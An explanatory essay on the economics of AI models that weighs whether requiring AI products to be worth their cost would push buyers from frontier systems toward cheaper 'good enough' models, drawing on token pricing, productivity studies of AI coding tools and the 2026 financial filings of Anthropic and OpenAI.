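# Would requiring AI products to be worth more than they cost favour cheaper "good enough" models over frontier systems?

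## The claim and the terms it uses

Companies that build large AI models sell them at very different prices. On one company's list, the most capable model costs eighty times as much per word as the cheapest. The most capable models on sale at a given date are called *frontier models*. A few well-funded companies, the *frontier labs*, make them; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. In 2026 the argument spread through the business press that investors' money had kept frontier models cheap, so customers had no reason to pick anything but the best. According to this argument, if AI products had to be worth more than they cost, customers would move to cheaper models that do the job nearly as well.

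The consumer version of the claim appears in Fast Company Middle East's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived*, which argued that all but the heaviest users could manage with something cheaper than a $200-a-month subscription from OpenAI or Anthropic. "You don't need Nobel scientist intelligence to appeal a parking ticket," Azeem Azhar, who founded the newsletter Exponential View, told the magazine. The corporate version followed in July, in The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest* (2026). Drawing on CNBC's reporting, the site described firms that spend millions of dollars a month on models and now look for the cheapest one that meets their quality standard. Inside Retail named the chief executives Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase among those who think smaller, cheaper models can handle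 a large share of corporate work.

People used frontier models for tasks as simple as appealing a parking ticket partly because of flat subscriptions. Subscribers paid nothing extra for putting an easy question to the best model in their plan. Inside companies, according to Inside Retail, managers often treated rising consumption as a sign of productivity, a habit that became known as "tokenmaxxing". In both cases, the person who chose the model did not bear the extra cost. That began to change when providers raised prices and throttled heavy use.

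### Training, inference and the bill

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating until the answer is complete. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine what the function does.

Training sets the model's numerical parameters. A lab runs huge quantities of text through the model, adjusting the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions, then refines the model with further practice and feedback. *Training cost* covers everything the lab spends before the model answers any request, including preliminary experiments. Inference means running the finished model, and *inference cost* recurs with every answer because each one uses processor time and electricity. Serving another customer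 adds nothing to the training cost of a model already on sale. A lab can therefore charge several times its inference cost and still not recover what it spent on training.

Most providers bill developers and companies by the *token*, the unit of text that models read and write. Puter's *Claude API Pricing* gives the usual rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Providers price input and output separately, and output commonly costs five times as much. Apidog explains that input includes the user's question and any standing instructions, retrieved documents and earlier turns of the conversation that the software sends with it. Output includes the model's intermediate reasoning and its calls to other programs.

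Those extras matter most for agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. Suppose each of ten steps adds 5,000 tokens to the record of the work, and the software sends the whole record back to the model every time. The record ends up 50,000 tokens long, but the customer has paid for 275,000 tokens of input. Providers discount text they have recently processed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million tokens for fresh input and $1 per million for this "cached" input. Even so, long agent runs explain how per-token prices could collapse while companies' AI bills tripled, as The Next Web reported in July.

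Two quantities drive the computing work behind an answer. A common approximation is

work ≈ 2 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and T is the number of tokens it processes. Doubling either one roughly doubles the arithmetic. A larger model costs more because N is larger, although many current models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. Longer reasoning costs more because T is larger.

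The effect of T can be large. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and customers can choose how much of this they want through an "effort" setting. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) compared effort settings by asking the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, a test he gives to every new model. At low effort, the drawing took seven seconds and cost 0.0936 cents. At maximum effort, the same request produced 67,647 tokens over five minutes and cost 3.3826 cents, about 36 times as much.

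Labs sell their models in price tiers. The table below uses Anthropic's prices because its tiers span almost the whole market. The frontier price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the middle price from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and the cheap price from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. The last column gives the cost of a request with about 7,500 words of input and about 1,500 words of output.

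| Tier | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 10,000 tokens in, 2,000 out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | 16 cents |
| Middle | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | 8 cents |
| Cheap | Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.2 cents |

OpenAI divides its range in much the same way. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. A third model, GPT-6 Luna, costs the same as Haiku and handles routine jobs such as summarising documents and extracting data from them.

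A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task. Franzen gives figures from FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real software project. Fable 5.2 at its "high" effort setting cost $6.72 a task on average. Opus 5.5, at half the price per token, earned a nearly identical score at maximum effort but cost $12.82 a task, nearly twice as much. The effort setting also matters, since Fable at maximum effort cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than it did one setting down. A *cheaper model* here therefore means one that costs clearly less per task than the frontier models, whatever its price per token.

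### Cheaper, smaller, older, open-weight

Writers on this subject often use four different terms interchangeably. "Cheaper" describes what a task costs. "Smaller" describes how many parameters the model has, which the leading American labs rarely publish for their commercial models. "Older" describes the release date. "Open-weight" describes a model released on terms that let anyone download its parameters and run it on suitable hardware.

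Claude Haiku 5.5 is cheap and small, but it came out only in October 2026, and Anthropic sells it purely as a hosted service. Older models can be more expensive, so a buyer who goes back a generation to save money may pay more for a less capable model. Haiku 4.5, released a year earlier, cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, ten times the new model's basic rate. The true gap is a little narrower, since Willison found that the new model splits the same long prompt into about 1.25 times as many tokens. Similarly, in September, the outgoing GPT-5.6 Sol cost exactly twice as much as the GPT-6 Sol that replaced it, according to Franzen (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*.

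Open-weight models vary just as much. Some are small enough to run on a good desktop computer, while Kimi K2, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Open-weight models are not always cheaper than closed ones. In Franzen's September table, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output at peak hours, while OpenAI's closed Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50. Open-weight models differ economically from closed ones because any hosting company can offer the same model, and a host that did not train it has no training cost to recover.

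A cheaper model is not necessarily weaker. Anthropic's Opus 5 cost less to run than the company's Fable 5 and did better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A small new model can also match a large one from the recent past. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that the model matched the coding ability of Sonnet 4, a leading model five months earlier, at a third of the cost.

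These distinctions determine which companies lose revenue when a customer switches to a cheaper model. A firm that moves its routine work from Fable to Haiku pays Anthropic less but remains a customer. The software startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek-V4, as its founder recounted in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Anthropic lost the account, and the revenue left the frontier labs altogether.

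### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Investors fund frontier labs on expectations of future profit, so the labs' prices do not reflect full cost.
2. A *value test*, meaning a requirement that an AI product's worth exceed its cost, would make buyers face that cost.
3. For most tasks a cheaper model delivers nearly the same value as a frontier model.
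4. Buyers would therefore switch, and frontier systems would lose revenue and funding.

The first premise combines a claim about where labs get their money with a claim about what they charge, and the second does not follow from the first. A lab could depend on investors while charging well above inference cost, if training its next model used up the difference. Only the labs' accounts can show which description fits, since low prices can also result from greater efficiency. When OpenAI halved the price of Sol in September, it credited improvements in inference and caching, and a spokesperson told Franzen that the new rates were permanent.

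The second premise depends on who applies the test. A finance director who asks whether the company's AI spending is worth what it costs is applying a value test at today's list prices. If those prices leave out part of the training cost, so does the director's calculation. Buyers would face the full cost only if the labs raised their prices, and the labs would need a reason to do that, such as investors who insist on profit. Pressure from either customers or investors could push buyers toward cheaper models, but investor pressure would do so only if the first premise is true.

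The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A model is *good enough* for a task when a better one would cost more than the improvement is worth, so the premise is that most tasks have a cheaper model that is good enough. Anthropic has a financial incentive to sell its more expensive models, yet it recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5, at half of Fable's price per token, for most everyday coding and office work. Fast Company Middle East also cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which reports that models rose within a year from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a test can't distinguish between models that all score near the top, and harder tests may still show differences.

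Anthropic's own comparison of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 shows that the gap between them depends heavily on the task. On FrontierCode, Opus scored 45.5% and Fable 49.1%, a difference many buyers would ignore. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, Opus scored 21.3% and Fable 41.3%, or about one project in five against two in five. There are more doubts about even cheaper models. Max Weinbach, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, told Fast Company Middle East that small models such as Google's Gemma 4 do well at light work but tend to break down when users ask them to build software, because "the model just isn't capable".

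The fourth premise has two steps, that switching leads to lost revenue and that lost revenue leads to lost funding. Investors evidently worry about the second. In late July, when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares, The Next Web relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the shift to basic models threatened the companies' valuations. This makes sense because, as the site had written earlier that month, the industry justified hundreds of billions of dollars of investment on the assumption that bigger models would stay decisively better.

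The first step is less certain. Customers who trade down may stay with the same lab, as the Fable user who moves to Haiku does, and lower prices may bring in enough new work to make up the difference. Azhar, whose parking ticket example illustrates the third premise, does not accept the fourth. He expects cheap models to create new users and habits, and those habits to "generate demand for capabilities that only the frontier can satisfy".

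The rival view is that the checking, repair and harm caused by a wrong answer often far outweigh the price of the tokens that produced it. A strict value test can then favour the best model. Weinbach thinks consumers already reason this way, since almost all of them would rather pay $20 a month for a nearly certain right answer than run a virtually free model six times to get one.

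## Whose value, which costs, and who applies the test

People who say they want AI to be worth more than it costs could have at least three different tests in mind, and a model can pass one and fail another. Someone who would rather pay $20 a month than check six free answers is weighing a product's worth against its price. A lab's shareholders want to know whether subscription revenue will ever repay what the lab spent on training.

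Under the *buyer's test*, a product passes if it is worth more to the customer than the customer pays for it. Finance departments apply this test when they review software spending. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for rating models on the same idea, using providers' prices as the cost and including a human expert among the buyer's options. If a specialist would solve a problem for $10, a model that costs $12 per correct answer is a bad buy, however valuable the answer is.

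The *serving test* compares a model's revenue with the cost of running it. A lab's managers need it to decide whether to keep selling a model and how many chips to give it. Lenders care too, because the lab pays interest from the cash left after running costs. Dylan Patel, who analyses the chip industry, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that GPT-4 once cost OpenAI more to serve than it brought in, but that the leading models of 2026 earn far more than they cost to run.

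The *lifetime test* is harder to pass because the surplus over running cost has to repay the training cost before customers move to a newer model. Shareholders apply it, since they get only what remains after the lab has paid everyone else. In March, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicted that public investors in OpenAI and Anthropic would demand growing earnings and wider margins.

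People often substitute one test for another. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, excludes the labs' spending on new data centres and concludes that the labs already make money, based on the cost of serving customers. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wonders whether OpenAI will switch ChatGPT off next month, but not for an investor deciding whether to pay for the next model.

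### Paying back the training cost

How much a model must sell to pass the lifetime test follows from two numbers:

required sales = training cost ÷ share of revenue left after inference

Suppose a hypothetical frontier model costs $2 billion to train and leaves 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after inference. It needs $3.33 billion in lifetime sales to recover its training cost. A follower, a lab that builds a smaller model using methods others have already worked out, might spend $0.1 billion on training. It charges much less, so it keeps only 20 cents of each dollar, but it needs just $0.5 billion in sales. The table shows the results if each model has $2.5 billion in sales.

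| | Frontier model | Follower's model |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $2.0 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Left from each revenue dollar after inference | 60 cents | 20 cents |
| Sales needed to repay training | $3.33 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Surplus over inference at $2.5 billion of sales | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Result after training cost | $0.5 billion loss | $0.4 billion profit |

The frontier model easily passes the serving test, with three times the follower's surplus, but it fails the lifetime test. The result depends as much on time as on margin. At $500 million of sales a month, the frontier model would take just under seven months to pay for itself, so a rival's release in month five is enough to make it fail the test.

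Price competition also makes it harder for the frontier lab to recover its $2 billion. Suppose a good-enough rival forces the lab to cut its price by a quarter. Usage that sold for $1 now sells for 75 cents and still costs 40 cents to serve, which leaves 35 cents instead of 60. The lab would have to sell 71% more usage to recover the same amount.

If the lab's managers realise in month four that the model will never reach $3.33 billion in sales, they should keep selling it anyway. The $2 billion is a *sunk cost*, so no decision they make now can recover it, and each further dollar of sales still contributes 60 cents. They could cut the price by more than half and still gain a little on every sale. The good reason to retire the model early would be that its chips could earn more elsewhere, for example by serving a newer model.

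The lab has not yet spent the money for its next model, so funders can still refuse. A funder who has just recovered only $1.5 billion of a $2 billion investment will want a reason to expect a better return. A strict lifetime test would therefore leave today's frontier models on sale but affect whether labs train their successors, and buyers might not notice the effect for months.

### Profit per model and profit per company

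Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a lab's annual losses are misleading about the business. In August 2025 he told Stripe co-founder John Collison that he prefers to treat each model as a separate business. In his example, quoted in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. The lab also spends $1 billion in 2024 training a successor. Leaving running costs aside, the first model has earned twice its training cost, but the company's accounts for 2024 show an $800 million loss.

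Amodei gave a fuller version on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, again with made-up figures, to show how "each model makes money, but the company loses money." In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, for a lifetime profit of $2 billion, while the lab spends $10 billion on the next model.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that training the next model is part of the business of selling the current one. He said a lab that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. He added that a lab's margin depends on how good the alternative is. The same reasoning applies to cheaper models. A buyer will pay at most the price of the alternative plus whatever the difference in quality is worth, so the better the cheap models get, the less a frontier lab can charge for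 higher quality.

Amodei replied that training budgets cannot outgrow the economy forever. Once they level off, he expects high entry costs to leave three or four labs with distinct products and moderate profits, much as in cloud computing. He may be right about where the industry will settle. But while each model costs several times as much as the last, the profit on the old model does not cover the cost of the new one, and someone else has to pay the difference.

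Even in a settled industry, a single year's profit could mislead. Amodei imagined a lab that spends $100 billion a year on computing and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The lab makes $50 billion. But it has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, before it knows how much customers will want. If demand falls short, the spare chips go to research and the lab may report a loss; if demand is higher than expected, research gets fewer chips and profits jump. Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (2026) covers his warning that a large enough mistake would ruin the company. Accounting rules can also distort reported profit. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's $80 billion "loss" came from revaluing notes as its stock rose, in a half-year when its cash flow was positive.

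The closest thing to a lifetime test of a real model comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) used press reports and OpenAI's own statements to estimate what GPT-5 earned and cost. They could not separate GPT-5 from OpenAI's other products, so they counted everything the company sold between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and GPT-5.2's in December. They estimated revenue at $6 billion and inference costs at $4 billion, a gross margin of about 30%. This passes the serving test, but the margin is below the 60% to 80% that software companies usually keep. Staff pay, marketing and administration then used up most of the $2 billion surplus.

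GPT-5 did much worse on the lifetime test. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch alone. At the estimated margin, recovering that would have taken about $15 billion of sales, or ten months at GPT-5's average rate. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Sevilla and his co-authors compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses value very quickly.

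Both results depend on choices about what to count. OpenAI spent between 40% and 50% of its inference computing on free users, and treating that expense as advertising would raise the gross margin to 60% or more. Adding work on the earlier reasoning models that led to GPT-5 to the $5 billion would make the result worse, while subtracting research that will also benefit GPT-6 would make it better. Sevilla and colleagues think an unprofitable model may be worth funding because its research benefits later models and because visible progress attracts customers and capital.

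### Why worth is hard to show

A customer applying the buyer's test knows the price but has to estimate what the product is worth. The labs can't supply that figure, because they charge about the same for tokens of very different value. Amodei contrasted a model that tells someone to restart a Mac, which might be worth anything from a few cents to a dollar, with one that tells a drug company how to rearrange a molecule, which could be worth tens of millions. The drug company keeps nearly all of that gain as *consumer surplus*, the difference between what a purchase is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. Because this surplus never appears in the lab's revenue, a product can pass the buyer's test by a wide margin while its maker fails the lifetime test.

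Gains can also disappear inside the customer's organisation. The best evidence comes from programming, because software leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Going back a year reduced the risk that the comparison group was using AI undetected.

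The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together they raised commits, which are saved batches of changes, by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the finished versions people can install, rose by only 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work alone because they cannot publish releases themselves.

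Developers may take up a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and the packaging tool Docker raised them by 23%, far less than the AI tools did. The study covers only public projects, so it provides little evidence about the software that companies write for themselves.

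In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps grew from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet, and it isn't clear from the data which explanation is right.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which becomes part of the product when it is merged. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose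 AI use had stayed the same.

The firm achieved its doubling in the tenth month, with pull requests per active developer rising from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The typical pull request also nearly doubled in length, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Reversals reveal only faults that somebody notices fairly soon, so the steady reversal rate is weaker evidence of quality than it may seem.

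Meanwhile, monthly spending on Claude Code, the firm's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. He and his colleagues could not fully separate the effect of AI from other changes at the firm, but they estimate that it increased output between 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold. On those figures, AI accounted for 15 to 23 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests, at a token cost of roughly $37 to $58 for each additional one, not counting the time people spent on review. Whether the spending was worthwhile depends on the value of the extra changes to the firm, which the study did not measure.

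The slow start suggests that short pilots can mislead. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the later gain went to heavy users. The heaviest quarter roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing, although productive people may simply use AI more. A finance department that judged the project after a few weeks would have missed most of the benefit and also most of the cost, since the bill grew twentyfold in nine months.

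### What a failed test says about expensive models

A company that cannot find any benefit from AI has a reason to spend less on it, but not necessarily to switch to a cheaper model, because tokens are only part of what AI costs. Staff also have to direct and check the work, and an hour of their time costs the same whichever model they use. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on a frontier model and $300,000 on this staff time, and gets $350,000 of benefit, for a loss of $50,000. If a model at a tenth of the price needed the same staff time and produced the same benefit, the firm would gain $40,000. If weaker answers cut the benefit to $250,000, the firm would lose $60,000 and should use neither model.

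The case against expensive models in particular therefore depends on how much a better model adds to the final result. Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, much of it human. When they fitted the model to the autocomplete results, they found that these two inputs are very poor substitutes for each other. Their formula implies that even with an unlimited supply of code, the next stage could produce only about 59% more unless people also put more effort into it. Autocomplete alone had already raised that stage's output by 51%. If a cheap tool gets a firm most of the way to such a limit, a model that writes better code can add little more.

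The ceiling rises when AI takes over some of the later work. Agents working alongside developers increased the number of files changed, the stage right after writing code, by 187%, well above the ceiling calculated for autocomplete. An expensive model might therefore justify its price by needing less supervision or handling reviews, even if it writes code no faster. The ceiling is a rough estimate because the calculation is highly simplified and assumes the same relationship at every stage.

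The two studies reach different conclusions about whether better models have raised output so far. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of Claude Code on its early users declined and then levelled off under two versions of Anthropic's Opus model, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the period studied, showed no such rise. He and colleagues found no additional gain for AI users over non-users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5. Their test is weaker on this point because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the firm's records do not show which model anyone used.

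Even a clear gain from Opus 4.5 would show the benefit of a newer model, not of a more expensive one. Neither study compared developers using a frontier model with similar developers using a cheap one over the same period.

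## Whether frontier labs are funded by expectations or by returns

The argument's first premise is that investors fund frontier AI in the hope of future returns, which keeps its price below its full cost. Until 2026, outsiders had to judge this from leaks and estimates because Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies. Better evidence came that year. In June, the journalist Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and in October, Anthropic filed a prospectus, which a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The premise fits one of these labs much better than the other.

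### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $1.16 billion in the same months of 2025. Its largest expense is computing, both to serve customers and for research. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing at the end of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in just over $2, with revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion. The ratio improved because, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Anthropic had reserved capacity in advance at a cost that did not rise with use, and its sales then grew much faster than that cost.

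Whether this was a profit depends on which costs are counted. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports three results for the same six months: a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted operating profit of about $1.6 billion.

Most of Anthropic's net loss, $72.4 billion, came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender pays $1 billion for notes exchangeable for $1 billion of shares, and the shares triple in value, the notes are worth about $3 billion. The company records the extra $2 billion as a loss, though it pays out no money. Anthropic's loss was so large because investors had come to value the company much more highly.

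The adjusted profit excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions, which together came to about $2.3 billion. Pay in shares uses no cash, but it is a cost to the existing owners because it reduces their stake in the company. It also funds the company on expectations, since employees accept shares in place of cash only if they think the shares will be worth something.

The cash figures are harder to dispute. Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in the half-year, and it spent only $482 million on property and equipment. Mowshowitz noted that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. On those figures, it had so far used about $10 billion of its investors' money.

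In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. In filing text quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. The short-term contracts cost much more than its multi-year deals. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

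*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. These figures replace the $16.8 billion of revenue and 11% margin that circulated in October. They also complicate Amodei's suggestion that a lab's profits jump when demand runs ahead of plans, because Anthropic rented more chips at a price that wiped out its operating profit.

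### OpenAI's losses

The best source for OpenAI's 2025 results is *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (Zitron, 2026). Zitron is a persistent critic of the industry, but he worked from audited documents and says the Financial Times verified them independently. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss also included a $41.55 billion charge, mostly from the same kind of revaluation that inflated Anthropic's.

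Delivering its products cost OpenAI $7.5 billion, which left $5.57 billion of revenue. Sales and marketing cost $5.73 billion, slightly more than what was left. Research and development cost another $19.18 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue. Revenue therefore covered the cost of serving customers and nearly all of sales and marketing, while investors paid for the rest, including all research and development.

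OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly since then, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the adjusted operating loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third. In dollars, the loss still rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The Financial Times reported a larger operating loss of $13.5 billion for the third quarter, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). The difference is presumably expenses that the adjusted figure leaves out, such as pay in shares.

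The table compares the two labs by operating result, before any adjustments. The last column divides total operating costs by revenue.

| Lab and period | Revenue | Operating result | Cost per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion loss | $3.37 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion loss | $2.60 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $13.5 billion loss | $2.35 |
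| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.1 billion loss | $2.81 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion loss | $1.04 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | $1.03 |

The comparison makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. Anthropic's revenue and costs therefore both include the partner's cut, which moves its costs per dollar of revenue closer to $1 without changing its loss in dollars. The effect could be noticeable, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it cannot explain the gap between $1.03 and $2.35.

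In mid-2025, Anthropic was spending $2.81 for each dollar it earned, a position much like OpenAI's now. It roughly broke even within a year because its revenue grew fourteenfold. OpenAI's investors may reasonably hope for something similar. However, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) covers reports that the company's *annualised revenue*, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations.

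OpenAI also expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, and investors have become harder to persuade. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. After demand fell short, it cut the target to up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Investors complained to the newspaper about how fast OpenAI was spending and how little they could see of its finances.

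A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, it would last almost three years at the 2026 rate. But OpenAI still depends on expectations, because it cannot keep up its present research spending indefinitely unless someone believes in its future profits.

### Google and the makers of cheaper models

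Google, by contrast, can pay for its Gemini models out of the large profits its parent company, Alphabet, earns from search advertising and other businesses. Alphabet does not report Gemini as a separate business, so outsiders cannot calculate the figure in the table's last column for it. Gemini might be very profitable or might lose billions. Either way, Google does not have to persuade new investors before it trains the next model, and it could sell below cost for years if its managers thought the market worth winning.

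Those profits also support a rival, Anthropic. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March, and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Amazon bought about $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion more. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing capacity, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as revenue.

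Many companies that make cheaper models would also fail the test applied to frontier labs, though critics of those labs rarely apply it to them. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese labs that undercut the American ones, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 after years of spending several times their revenue. Their investors were also paying for expected growth. DeepSeek started with money from a Chinese hedge fund. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December and can fund it from its other businesses. The cheapest models from OpenAI and Anthropic come from labs whose research budgets depend on their full range of models.

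A requirement to cover full costs would put pressure on cheap models as well as frontier ones. Open-weight models have some protection, because a downloaded model stays available even if its maker goes bankrupt. But somebody still has to pay to train its replacement, and hosting fees that go to other companies do not fund that training.

### Covering costs is different from justifying a valuation

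A company can cover its costs and still be valued at far more than its present earnings justify. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its share sale totalled 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17% on their first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). To get this figure, the company scaled up 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions. It relied on internal data that nobody outside has verified. The first-day valuation was therefore

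$1,750 billion ÷ $81 billion ≈ 22 times annualised revenue

OpenAI's ratio of valuation to revenue is slightly higher, at 25 times, based on the $1.25 trillion valuation it is seeking and annualised revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, or $10 billion a year, so its shareholders were paying around 170 times annualised profit.

Suppose investors eventually want the company to be worth no more than 25 times its annual profit. To be worth $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would then have to earn $70 billion a year. At a profit margin of 30%, that would take $233 billion of annual revenue, nearly three times the October rate. Growth on that scale is possible for a company whose sales rose 47% in a single quarter, but it has not happened yet, so anyone who bought the shares in November was paying for expected growth.

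The new shareholders will have little formal power to insist on profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust chooses a majority of the board. Shareholders can still sell, which would lower the share price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money again. How much that would hurt Anthropic depends on how much it has promised to spend.

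### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity. Published totals differ widely because its first prospectus left the overall total blank, and journalists and analysts added up different parts of that total. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, warns that the categories in the filing overlap and cannot simply be summed. The table lists the main totals, including two from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

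| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
| $630 billion | Seven agreements for computing services and leased equipment | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | An overall estimate from the October prospectus | Mowshowitz |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the November filing, including leases that have not started | EconoTimes |

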